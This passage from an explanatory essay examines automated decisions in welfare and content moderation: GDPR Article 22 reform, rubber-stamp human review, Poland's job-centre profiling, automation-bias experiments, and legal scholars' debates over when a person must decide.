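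The change to the contract exception would have had clearer effects. Today a bank may struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for a loan when an employee could read the application. Under the Commission's text, a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. That would not have affected Ilse, who has no contract with the agency, but it would have given Meta a better argument that its contract with Pavel justified an automatic ban.

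The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, has been more cautious. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed an early Council draft that left out the weakening of Article 22. A later draft, of 21 May 2026, kept much of the Commission's rewrite but restored the phrase "right not to be subject", according to Barczentewicz, whose organisation had supported several of the Commission's other GDPR changes. The later draft also moved the point about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide courts but does not bind them.

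The Council agreed its negotiating position, which may differ from the May draft, on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that talks could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its own position. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

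### A token human step

Both the EU and the British rules stop applying once a person is genuinely involved in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who changes nothing. Suppose Ilse's agency has an official confirm each refusal. The official has 400 files to clear in a seven-hour day, about a minute each, and confirms 398. If this counts as a human decision, Ilse loses the protection of Article 22, although she is hardly better off than if the software had refused her without review. Researchers can test whether reviewers given more time would correct the software, but the law still has to define what counts as involvement.

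European regulators' guidance says that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. British law now makes the same distinction with a test of "meaningful human involvement", which ministers can define further. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic.

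Ilse would find it hard to prove that the decision in her case was fully automated, because she can't see how long the official spent on her file or how often officials depart from the software. She might ask the agency how the system works, but her clearest right to that information also depends on the decision being fully automated. Pavel has a similar problem if Meta tells him that a person reviewed his complaint. The DSA bars Meta from deciding his complaint solely by software, but it doesn't say how much time or thought the person must give it.

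SCHUFA offers one way to resolve this, because its test is how much the score determines the result. A court could apply the same test to the official's minute of review. Counting the refusals she confirms would not be enough, since software that is nearly always right would also lead to 398 confirmations out of 400. The court would need to know whether she saw the evidence, had time to read it and could reverse the result without asking a manager. Agencies could routinely record this information and give it to claimants with the decision. The Council's May draft would have the EU's data protection board write criteria for automated decisions under Article 22, and those criteria could specify what the records should contain.

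## What experiments show about human review

The official who confirms Ilse's refusal after a minute is invented, but Polish job centres worked in a similar way between 2014 and 2019. Their software sorted unemployed people into three groups, and staff could change the result but hardly ever did. That matters only if the software was often wrong and the staff could have corrected its mistakes. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people correct software.

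### Poland's three profiles

The Polish system ran on fixed rules, although Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, note that other researchers have mistaken it for AI. It worked in six steps:

1. The software answered eight questions from existing records, such as the person's age, gender and education.
2. A counsellor interviewed the person and ticked answers to sixteen more.
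3. The software gave the answers 0 to 8 points each, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ.
4. It added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, and multiplied the totals by set coefficients.
5. It compared the results with fixed limits and recommended a profile.
6. The counsellor accepted the profile, or changed it and typed in a reason.

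The shares in this table come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

| Profile | Who was in it | Share | What they could get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | People likely to find work soon | 2–5% | Job placement, and some other help if justified |
| II | People who needed some support | About two-thirds | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs |
| III | People with serious difficulties | About 30% | Special programmes that job centres rarely ran |

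People in the third profile got almost nothing, and nobody could appeal against a profile, so the counsellor was the main safeguard. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a 2015 ministry figure that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share below 4%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it was low in every account. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. This is consistent with the 0.58%, because a counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two.

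The software made it easier for counsellors to accept a profile than to change it. They had to give a reason only if they changed the profile, and a green warning reminded them that the system recorded every change. They also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

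Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that researchers have concentrated on mental shortcuts and neglected the conditions in which staff work, which she groups into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish case has examples of all four. The ministry's policy of uniform national standards discouraged exceptions, job centres were short of staff, counsellors disagreed about their professional role, and the technology displayed the green warning. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many counsellors treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others treated the profile as one part of their own assessment.

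The low override rate understates the counsellors' influence, because they could also change the result through the answers they ticked. The form listed 22 obstacles to finding work but left out homelessness and criminal records. For a homeless person, one counsellor might tick "too much competition" and another "health restrictions". Some made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Unemployed people could not see which answers their counsellor had ticked. Assessors in Australian aged care could not override the result, so they could affect it only through the form.

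Counsellors accepted nearly every profile, but the profiles were not accurate. The formula behind them never measured each person's needs, although the law required this. The ministry adjusted the formula to put 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and later quietly changed the target to 15–70–15. The ministry never tried to estimate people's chances of finding work. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a method for measuring traits through questionnaires.

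In an official evaluation, 44% of Polish job centres called the profiling of unemployed people useless in their daily work. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified the personal data it used. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

The Polish figures cannot show whether counsellors trusted the software too much or were too rushed to question its advice. Experiments can help answer this because researchers control the advice and know when it is wrong.

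Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the software gave no alert, such as an investigator who ignores a false claim with a low risk score. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite other evidence against it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews the research on both. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the true rate. Automation bias persisted even after people received training and instructions to check the output. Explanations did not reliably help either, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

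People who do overrule software often do it badly. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites a more encouraging result from child welfare, where staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Most of the studies he reviews used older, simpler systems, and many concern courts and policing.

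*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first, the 605 participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. In the second, the 904 participants showed selective adherence, following advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. They did this whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

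The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. The experiments therefore don't show that civil servants follow stereotypes, but they give little reason to rely on civil servants to resist them.

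*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested the kind of human oversight that the EU's AI Act relies on. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own biases still affected them. Improving the system therefore reduced bias more than human oversight did. A reviewer who sees one application at a time may have no way of noticing that the system rejects more women than men.

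Training for a particular job may help reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point with a demographically similar sample of the public. Everyone tried to identify a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the advice. Caseworkers might also do better than the public in their own field, but they may never learn whether a refusal was right, whereas each target in the experiment had a correct identification.

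### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. People rejected some of the AI's good advice and accepted some of its bad advice, so the combination often did worse than the AI alone.

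The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with, as two of the experiments illustrate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People were better than the AI at recognising birds, and probably knew when to ignore it. They were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. The same pattern held across the experiments. Combining people and AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better alone, and reduced it by 0.54 where the AI was better alone.

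A moderator who speaks a local dialect could therefore improve on a model that barely knows it, but might make a good spam filter's results worse. Combinations of people and AI also did better when people were creating something, such as text, than when they were choosing between options, though far fewer experiments tested creative tasks. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems they tested are older than today's language models.

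### Reviewing the output of language models

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of ChatGPT on news headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but showing people its fact checks did not significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks written by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them. The participants were ordinary readers, not moderators, and newer models are more accurate.

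*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how the design of a review task affects reviewers by giving 2,784 people AI-generated suggestions to check in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. Paying people for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Labelling data is much less serious than deciding a benefit claim, but counsellors using the Polish software faced similar extra work when they disagreed with it.

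Language models could make automation bias worse because they can give a fluent reason for every answer. A moderator who reads that a post "contains a direct threat" may stop looking for the caption that shows the post is news reporting. The earlier experiments on explanations suggest the same risk, but they used simpler explanations, so the effect of language models on reviewers still needs testing.

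### What an imperfect reviewer costs

The cost rule in the first section assumed a reviewer who is always right. Suppose software proposes to penalise an account that has an 80% chance of having broken the rules. As before, a wrongful penalty costs 9, a missed violation costs 1 and a review costs 0.3. The expected cost of using a fallible reviewer is:

cost = 0.3 + 0.2 × 9 × (share of wrongful penalties she lets through) + 0.8 × 1 × (share of correct penalties she cancels)

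| What the platform does | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Uses a perfect reviewer | 0.30 |
| Uses a reviewer who reverses 90% of wrongful penalties and cancels 10% of correct ones | 0.56 |
| Does nothing | 0.80 |
| Uses a reviewer who reverses half of the wrongful penalties and cancels no correct ones | 1.20 |
| Penalises automatically | 1.80 |
| Uses a reviewer who always agrees with the software | 2.10 |

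A reviewer who always agrees is worse than no reviewer, because the platform pays for her time and the penalties stay the same. A reviewer who never cancels a correct penalty has to reverse at least 72% of the wrongful ones to do better than leaving the account alone.

The value of the reviewer who reverses half of them depends on what the platform would do without her. If it would penalise the account automatically, she lowers the expected cost from 1.80 to 1.20. But if it would leave the account alone because it didn't trust the software, and her presence persuades it to go ahead, the expected cost rises from 0.80 to 1.20.

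### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight often have this second effect. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others emphasise the discretion of the official who uses the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because the evidence suggests that reviewers can't do what the rules require.

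Green also argues that the rules do harm by making bad systems acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. Blame for mistakes then shifts from the managers who chose the system to the frontline worker who approved its output. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm only when people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. The Polish case supports his argument, since the counsellors' power to change a profile did not correct a formula built to produce fixed proportions.

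Green proposes that a government agency should explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human checks work. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the explanation.

Robodebt would have had trouble meeting the first requirement because its managers never properly evaluated the pilot. Amsterdam's welfare model is a harder case because it passed its tests but still failed on new applicants. The test results alone would not have prevented the pilot, though the recipients' council might have if it had had a veto. Approving a system in advance therefore can't replace measuring how it performs in use.

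Green's view of reviewers is also somewhat too pessimistic. The bird experiment and the Allegheny staff show that people can correct software when they have information the software lacks. But an agency that believes its staff can do this should have to demonstrate it, since so many others have been wrong.

### Conditions for effective review

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) offer a practical reply to Green in *Rethinking the Loop*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They agree with him that agencies should first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, and that review often fails. They also cite him for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, which is nearly the opposite of what he argues. Their main contribution is to set out what reviewers would need from benefits agencies.

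Reviewers need time, which is expensive. In one Polish job centre, interviews of about seven minutes allowed staff to see 60 to 70 people a day. At 20 minutes each, they would have seen about 23. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staffing to grow with the caseload, and accept that this will probably cancel some of the savings from automation. If an agency can't review decisions in time, they suggest it consider presuming in the claimant's favour, as New Zealand's ministry could have done during its backlog.

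Reviewers need independent evidence as much as they need time. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary of a claim can't notice that the software misread a payslip, so she needs the payslip itself. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), cited by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, wrong AI advice influenced people less if they made their own judgement first. The British checks on Universal Credit advances avoid this influence by hiding the score from staff.

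The reviewer must also have the authority to change the result. Some systems let staff adjust a decision only within a margin, and others require a justification for every change. But if software keeps underestimating how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, correcting each case by hand is a poor solution. Frontline staff need a way to report the pattern, and someone with more authority should fix the software.

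Reviewers should not face extra work or penalties for disagreeing with the software. An agency could ask for a one-line reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing, so that agreeing is no longer quicker. It should also avoid judging reviewers by how many files they close. Wagner et al. (2025) raise the related question of liability. A caseworker who is blamed for wrongly overriding the software, but never for wrongly accepting its recommendation, will learn to accept what it recommends.

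Finally, agencies have to measure whether review works. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend tracking overrides and investigating if they suddenly become rarer. This is useful, but an override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose software proposes 1,000 penalties and 200 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer reverses those 200. A reviewer who picks 200 at random has the same override rate, but on average reverses only 40 of the wrongful penalties and cancels 160 correct ones. With the costs used above, random review would cost slightly more than automatic penalties (1.90 against 1.80).

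An agency can tell these two reviewers apart by mixing into their work files whose correct outcome a panel has already established, including some that the software got wrong. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also argues for continuous assessment of human control, and warns that oversight without it could make things worse for the people affected. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that research does not yet show which kinds of review work best in benefits offices or how to train the staff, so agencies would have to run their own tests. If reviewers in the earlier example reversed only half of the wrongful penalties in such a test, the platform should stop penalising accounts at that score until either the reviewers or the software improved.

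## Arguments over which decisions need a person

If reviewers often fail to correct the software's mistakes, an agency can improve the conditions they work in, or it can improve the software and rely on reviewers less. Several American legal scholars favour the second option. Others argue that people should keep making some decisions however good the software becomes.

### Comparing software with real officials

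In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that government uses of AI fit well within existing American law. In a summary of their longer study, they say that sensible use of machine learning would make decisions more accurate, less biased and more efficient, though agencies should keep ways for officials to engage empathetically with the public.

The case for letting software decide depends on comparing it with the officials an agency really has. Coglianese writes in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review) that people follow "algorithms" too, and that the question is which ones work better. Software would at least be more consistent than the examiners who decide American disability claims. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) compared lenient examiners with strict ones and estimated that about 23% of applicants were marginal cases, whose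 chances depended on which examiner got the file.

But software can be consistently wrong, as Robodebt was. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automation can change the decision itself, because it favours facts that are easy to quantify. An agency might replace the question "how much help does this woman need?" with "what score do her answers produce?" Its software could then calculate the score more reliably than its staff had judged her need, and she could still get too little help.

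*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that algorithmic governance can meet legal demands for transparency, and emphasises explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Such an explanation may satisfy an American court, but it wouldn't tell Ilse, the invented housing benefit claimant, that the agency had recorded the wrong income for her.

### Notice, reasons and a hearing

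In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argued that automated systems had weakened two protections American agencies owe people, which are notice of a serious decision and a chance to object. The Living Library lists some of the results, including computers that ended cancer patients' Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, known as an audit trail, so nobody could check how they had reached it. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article by Citron and Ryan Calo, says that when programmers put wrong rules into benefit systems, they mostly did so by mistake or inattention.

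Under due process adapted to software, Ilse's notice would name the rule the software applied and the data it used. The hearing officer could follow the audit trail and ask whether the programmers had translated the law correctly, instead of assuming the computer was right. Citron also wants an "inquisitorial model of quality control", in which the authorities investigate the system themselves rather than leaving each claimant to prove it faulty. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) similarly want regulators to test scoring systems for accuracy and fairness, and individuals to have a real chance to challenge their scores.

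The usual American test of how much procedure someone is owed weighs the person's interest and the risk of a mistake against the cost to the government. Citron points out that this test works badly for software, because examining a system has a high fixed cost and its benefits are spread over many cases. Suppose an expert examination costs $200,000 and a claimant has wrongly lost $2,000. The examination costs far more than she lost, but if the same fault has cost 5,000 people $2,000 each, it would save them $10 million.

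Another weakness of hearings is that they reach only people who ask for them. Under Robodebt, the department corrected the debts of people who won at the tribunal but kept averaging everyone else's income. A hearing system therefore needs some way to correct the same problem for everyone affected when one claimant wins.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq (2020) concludes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people should not have a general right to have a person decide. He thinks machine decisions are feasible where there are many cases and enough past data to make good predictions, and he includes welfare decisions. He proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a calibrated score of 0.8 means that the predicted outcome happens in 80% of such cases. Huq uses the term more broadly, to require that the system also respect due process, privacy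 and equality.

Huq considers four reasons for preferring people: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the decision itself, and wider effects on society. On accuracy, he cites Flint, Michigan, which gave up an effective machine learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from the community. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. On reasons, he argues that software has them built in, because people chose its goals, data and features before it ran. He also doubts that facing an official is always more dignified, since someone whose welfare claim depends on a hurried stranger may find an impersonal system less humiliating.

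Individual appeals don't necessarily reduce the number of mistakes either. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge their children's correct low grades and win. The same thing could happen with benefits. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100 people, 50 appeal, and reviewers overturn 40 of their refusals. Another 200 people appeal against correct refusals, and reviewers mistakenly pay 60 of them. Total errors rise from 100 to 120.

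This example is a weaker argument against appeals than it looks, because some errors are worse than others. If wrongly refusing someone is nine times as bad as wrongly paying someone, the appeals cut the weighted total of errors from 900 to 600. A benefits agency could reasonably accept more errors if fewer people were left without rent money.

Huq's proposed right also does little for a person about whom a good system makes a mistake. His own article describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious person looked into the result. Better calibration would make such mistakes rarer, but it wouldn't identify the people who were still wrongly flagged.

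Huq discusses how relying entirely on machines makes each additional use of a government power cheaper, while requiring human involvement slows the government down. Robodebt closely fits this description, as its online system sent about as many letters in a week as staff had once investigated cases in a year. Huq accepts that slowing the government down is sometimes valuable but doubts that an individual right is the best way to do it. A legal limit on the number of letters would also have slowed Robodebt, and it would have protected people who never complained.

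### Evaluative judgement

The philosopher Scott Robbins would keep machines away from decisions that require an evaluative judgement, such as whether a person is suspicious or a remark is degrading. These judgements cannot be checked against a fact in the way an income figure can be checked against a payslip. People who let software decide what counts as suspicious or degrading also give up some control over what those standards mean. Huq partly agrees, and would not use machines for morally charged judgements or where there is nothing measurable to predict.

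Robbins' first point applies to officials too, because nobody can check their evaluative judgements against a fact, and two officials may disagree. A platform could test a model against the considered verdicts of a diverse panel, a test most moderators never face. Applying his view strictly would also mean leaving every insult online until a person had read it.

His point about control is stronger. People can keep control by deciding what counts as degrading, revising that decision as language changes, and judging the close cases themselves, while software removes the obvious ones. Benefit agencies have less need for this compromise. Deciding whether a family's crisis deserves an emergency payment takes judgement, but officials get few enough of these requests to read them.

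### Individual justice and statistical evidence

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, defends human judgement on the grounds of individual justice, the idea that each case should be decided on its own merits and not by generalising from other cases. A trained model generalises by design. Giving it more facts about Ilse only narrows the group of similar people it compares her with. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging such systems by how far they individualise the decision, how uncertain the result remains, and how much harm a mistake would do.

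Huq replies that people generalise too. An official asks about an unusual bank deposit because of what she has learned from other claimants. A machine can also receive detailed evidence about one person, while a rushed official may have only a summary.

Huq does allow one distinction. He thinks statistical evidence is adequate for predictions but weaker for establishing what somebody did. His example is a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, can be 90% confident that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen were another colour, the friend's belief would change but the owner's would not. Statistical evidence is like the owner's belief in this respect.

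Averaged income was the same kind of evidence as the owner's, because the average would have been the same whether or not a woman had misreported her earnings. Huq thinks the main loss is deterrence, which matters more to the state than to the individual. He seems to underrate the individual's interest, because someone who reported honestly has good reason to insist on evidence that would have been different if she had lied.

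That is a reason to demand better evidence, which doesn't always require a person, since software can read payslips. It also suggests that an agency can defend using a risk score to choose which claims to check, if the checks are light and the score is accurate enough, but should not treat the score as proof of fraud.

### Predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan use the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about the person based on that prediction. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they object, among other things, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that the outcome in the data may not be the one that matters, and that people can hardly contest a forecast. They also argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision.

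Suppose a job centre has one place left on a training course. Anna has a 90% chance of long-term unemployment, which the course would cut to 88%. Ben has a 50% chance, which it would cut to 30%. Even with perfect predictions, a tool that ranks people by risk gives the place to Anna, although Ben would gain ten times as much. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers questions meant to expose such mismatches between what a tool predicts and what the decision depends on, before an agency builds the tool.

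A job centre with 100 course places and 1,000 applicants still has to choose among them, and a caseworker who picks the people most likely to struggle is also predicting the future, perhaps less accurately than a tool would. This is a good argument for using a tool that has predicted better than caseworkers, but agencies often haven't compared the two. A job centre could also allocate some places by lottery, measure whom the course helped, and use the results to choose better next time.

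The criticism applies most directly to profiling unemployed people. Fraud scores and moderation classifiers mostly estimate something that is already true or false, such as whether a claim contains an error, so investigators can check at least some of the answers straight away. Bad labels can still be a problem, as they were for Amsterdam's model.

### The whole system or the banned user

On social media, the dispute is more about how to hold companies responsible for software's decisions than about whether software should make them. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that companies make the most important choices when they design the moderation system, before they judge individual posts. Lawmakers, in Douek's account, wrongly picture moderation as a court that applies rules to one post after another and hears appeals. Giving users ever more rights of appeal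 therefore produces "accountability theatre".

Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and wrongly removed posts by volunteers who were making masks. Restoring one volunteer's post would not have settled how many wrongful removals to accept in order to stop counterfeit masks. A moderator who sees only one post may also miss the reason for removing it. Douek told Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show* that most content in Russia's 2016 election operation was not particularly objectionable in itself, and that the problem was how the accounts worked together.

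Appeals are also a biased sample of errors. The Oversight Board once received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's removed. Douek points out that this does not mean Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. A company that adjusted its thresholds to satisfy appellants would become too lenient.

Douek wants regulators to examine the system continuously. A reviewer in Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, describes remedies such as audits, access to data, and staff who work for fair moderation and are protected from departments with other aims. The reviewer also warns that this compliance work, too, can end up being done for show.

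Klonick (2023) objects in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that individual decisions are part of the system, and that treating the two as opposed could undo user protections that scholars and advocates fought hard to win. She is also wary of Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

Athenia Rodney's case illustrates the objection. She lost the accounts of a group she had run for 17 years, and an audit showing that Meta's bans were 99% accurate would not have helped her. A statistical audit of posts could also easily miss a case like hers, in which hackers had taken over the accounts. An account ban does new damage every day it lasts, so a late review can matter more for a ban than for most posts. Douek fairly questions the value of reviewing a typical Facebook post six months after someone wrote it, because circumstances have changed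 by then.

Platforms could therefore have a person carefully review appeals from users who lose accounts or income, and rely more on random samples to find and correct mistakes with ordinary posts. Random samples would measure errors without the distortion that Douek describes.

### When nobody is responsible

Sharing a decision among several organisations can leave no one responsible for it. Suppose a programmer at a software company designs a fraud model, the company sells it to the agency handling Ilse's claim, and an official there refuses the claim because the model gave her a wrong score.

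| Who | What they might say | What they controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | "I built what the contract specified" | How the data and rules became software |
| Vendor | "The agency chose the threshold" | Testing, records and access to the model |
| Agency | "An official made the decision" | The purchase, the threshold and the staffing |
| Reviewer | "I had one minute, and the score was high" | Whether to question the score in that minute |

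All four statements could be true, and Ilse would still have nobody to hold responsible. Green warns that the reviewer, who had the least power, may then be blamed.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named a harder version of this problem the "responsibility gap". A system that learns may do things its makers could neither foresee nor control, so it can seem unfair to blame them. Robodebt's managers had no such excuse, because people wrote its rules and lawyers warned about them. Even with a trained model, the excuse is weaker than it seems, because an agency can't foresee that the model will misjudge Ilse, but it can learn from tests that the model misjudges, say, 8% of people like her. The agency is responsible for deciding to use the model anyway, or for not having run the tests.

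To assign responsibility in advance, an agency should make one senior official answerable for each system and give that official the power to switch it off. The agency should record the software version, data and threshold used, and what the reviewer saw. Its contract should prevent the vendor from keeping the model secret from courts and auditors. *The Automated Administrative State* goes further, arguing that agencies should adopt tools only when doing so strengthens the basis of their legitimacy. An agency that can't explain its own decisions would struggle to show that.

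Ilse should not have to wait while the others argue about fault. The agency made the decision in its own name, so it should pay her first and recover the money from the vendor later if the contract allows. Redress can be quick if the law doesn't require finding who was at fault first. Australia promised its Robodebt refunds three years before the Royal Commission reported on who was to blame.

### What claimants and other citizens would accept

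Governments often defend automation by pointing to faster decisions. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) ran three studies asking a total of 3,249 people how many extra wrongful rejections they would accept for faster decisions. In the first two, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely an AI system). In the third, they chose between pairs of AI systems.

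| Study | Participants | Waiting time with public servants | Extra wrongful rejections accepted, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, February 2022 | 987 | 8 weeks | 2.4 percentage points per week saved |
| UK, September 2022 | 1,462 | 4 weeks | 5 percentage points per week saved |
| US, December 2024 | 800 | 40 working days | 0.2 percentage points per 1% of time saved |

These averages come from the roughly half of participants who answered for themselves. In the other half, claimants had to answer as non-claimants would, and non-claimants as claimants would.

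Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale in the first study and 5.7 in the second. The third study suggests that much of this gap arose because claimants cared less about speed, the main benefit on offer. They gave speed 51% less weight than non-claimants did, and accuracy 9% less.

In the British study, non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, even though they could earn a small payment for each accurate guess. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than a point, an error that could be due to chance.

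The exchange rates are rough because participants were recruited online and judged imaginary systems, and the questions were ambiguous. If public servants wrongly reject 30 people in 100, as the third study assumed, "10% more" could mean 33 or 40 wrongful rejections. The studies also assumed that AI would be no more accurate than public servants, which Dong and colleagues note isn't always true.

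A population-wide average would largely hide claimants' views. About one in five people in the first American sample was a claimant, so a gap of 5.9 points moves the overall average by only about 1.2 points. The British study may also have counted some of the people most affected as non-claimants, because it defined claimants as people receiving Universal Credit, which excludes anyone the department had wrongly refused.

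A more fundamental reason not to let the average decide is that the gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit, and an agency adopts software that is a week faster but wrongly rejects 50 more of them. The average British participant would call that an even trade, but those 50 would lose the benefit while others gained a week, and most of the participants whose answers were averaged would be in neither group.

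Taxpayers have a legitimate interest in what the system costs, and a majority can vote to make a benefit less generous, but it would have to change the conditions openly. Accepting a higher rate of wrongful rejection takes money from people who still meet the conditions, without anyone having to defend the cut. Dong and colleagues recommend involving potential claimants in the design of these systems. Amsterdam consulted a council that included benefit recipients, but went ahead with its pilot after the council asked it to stop.
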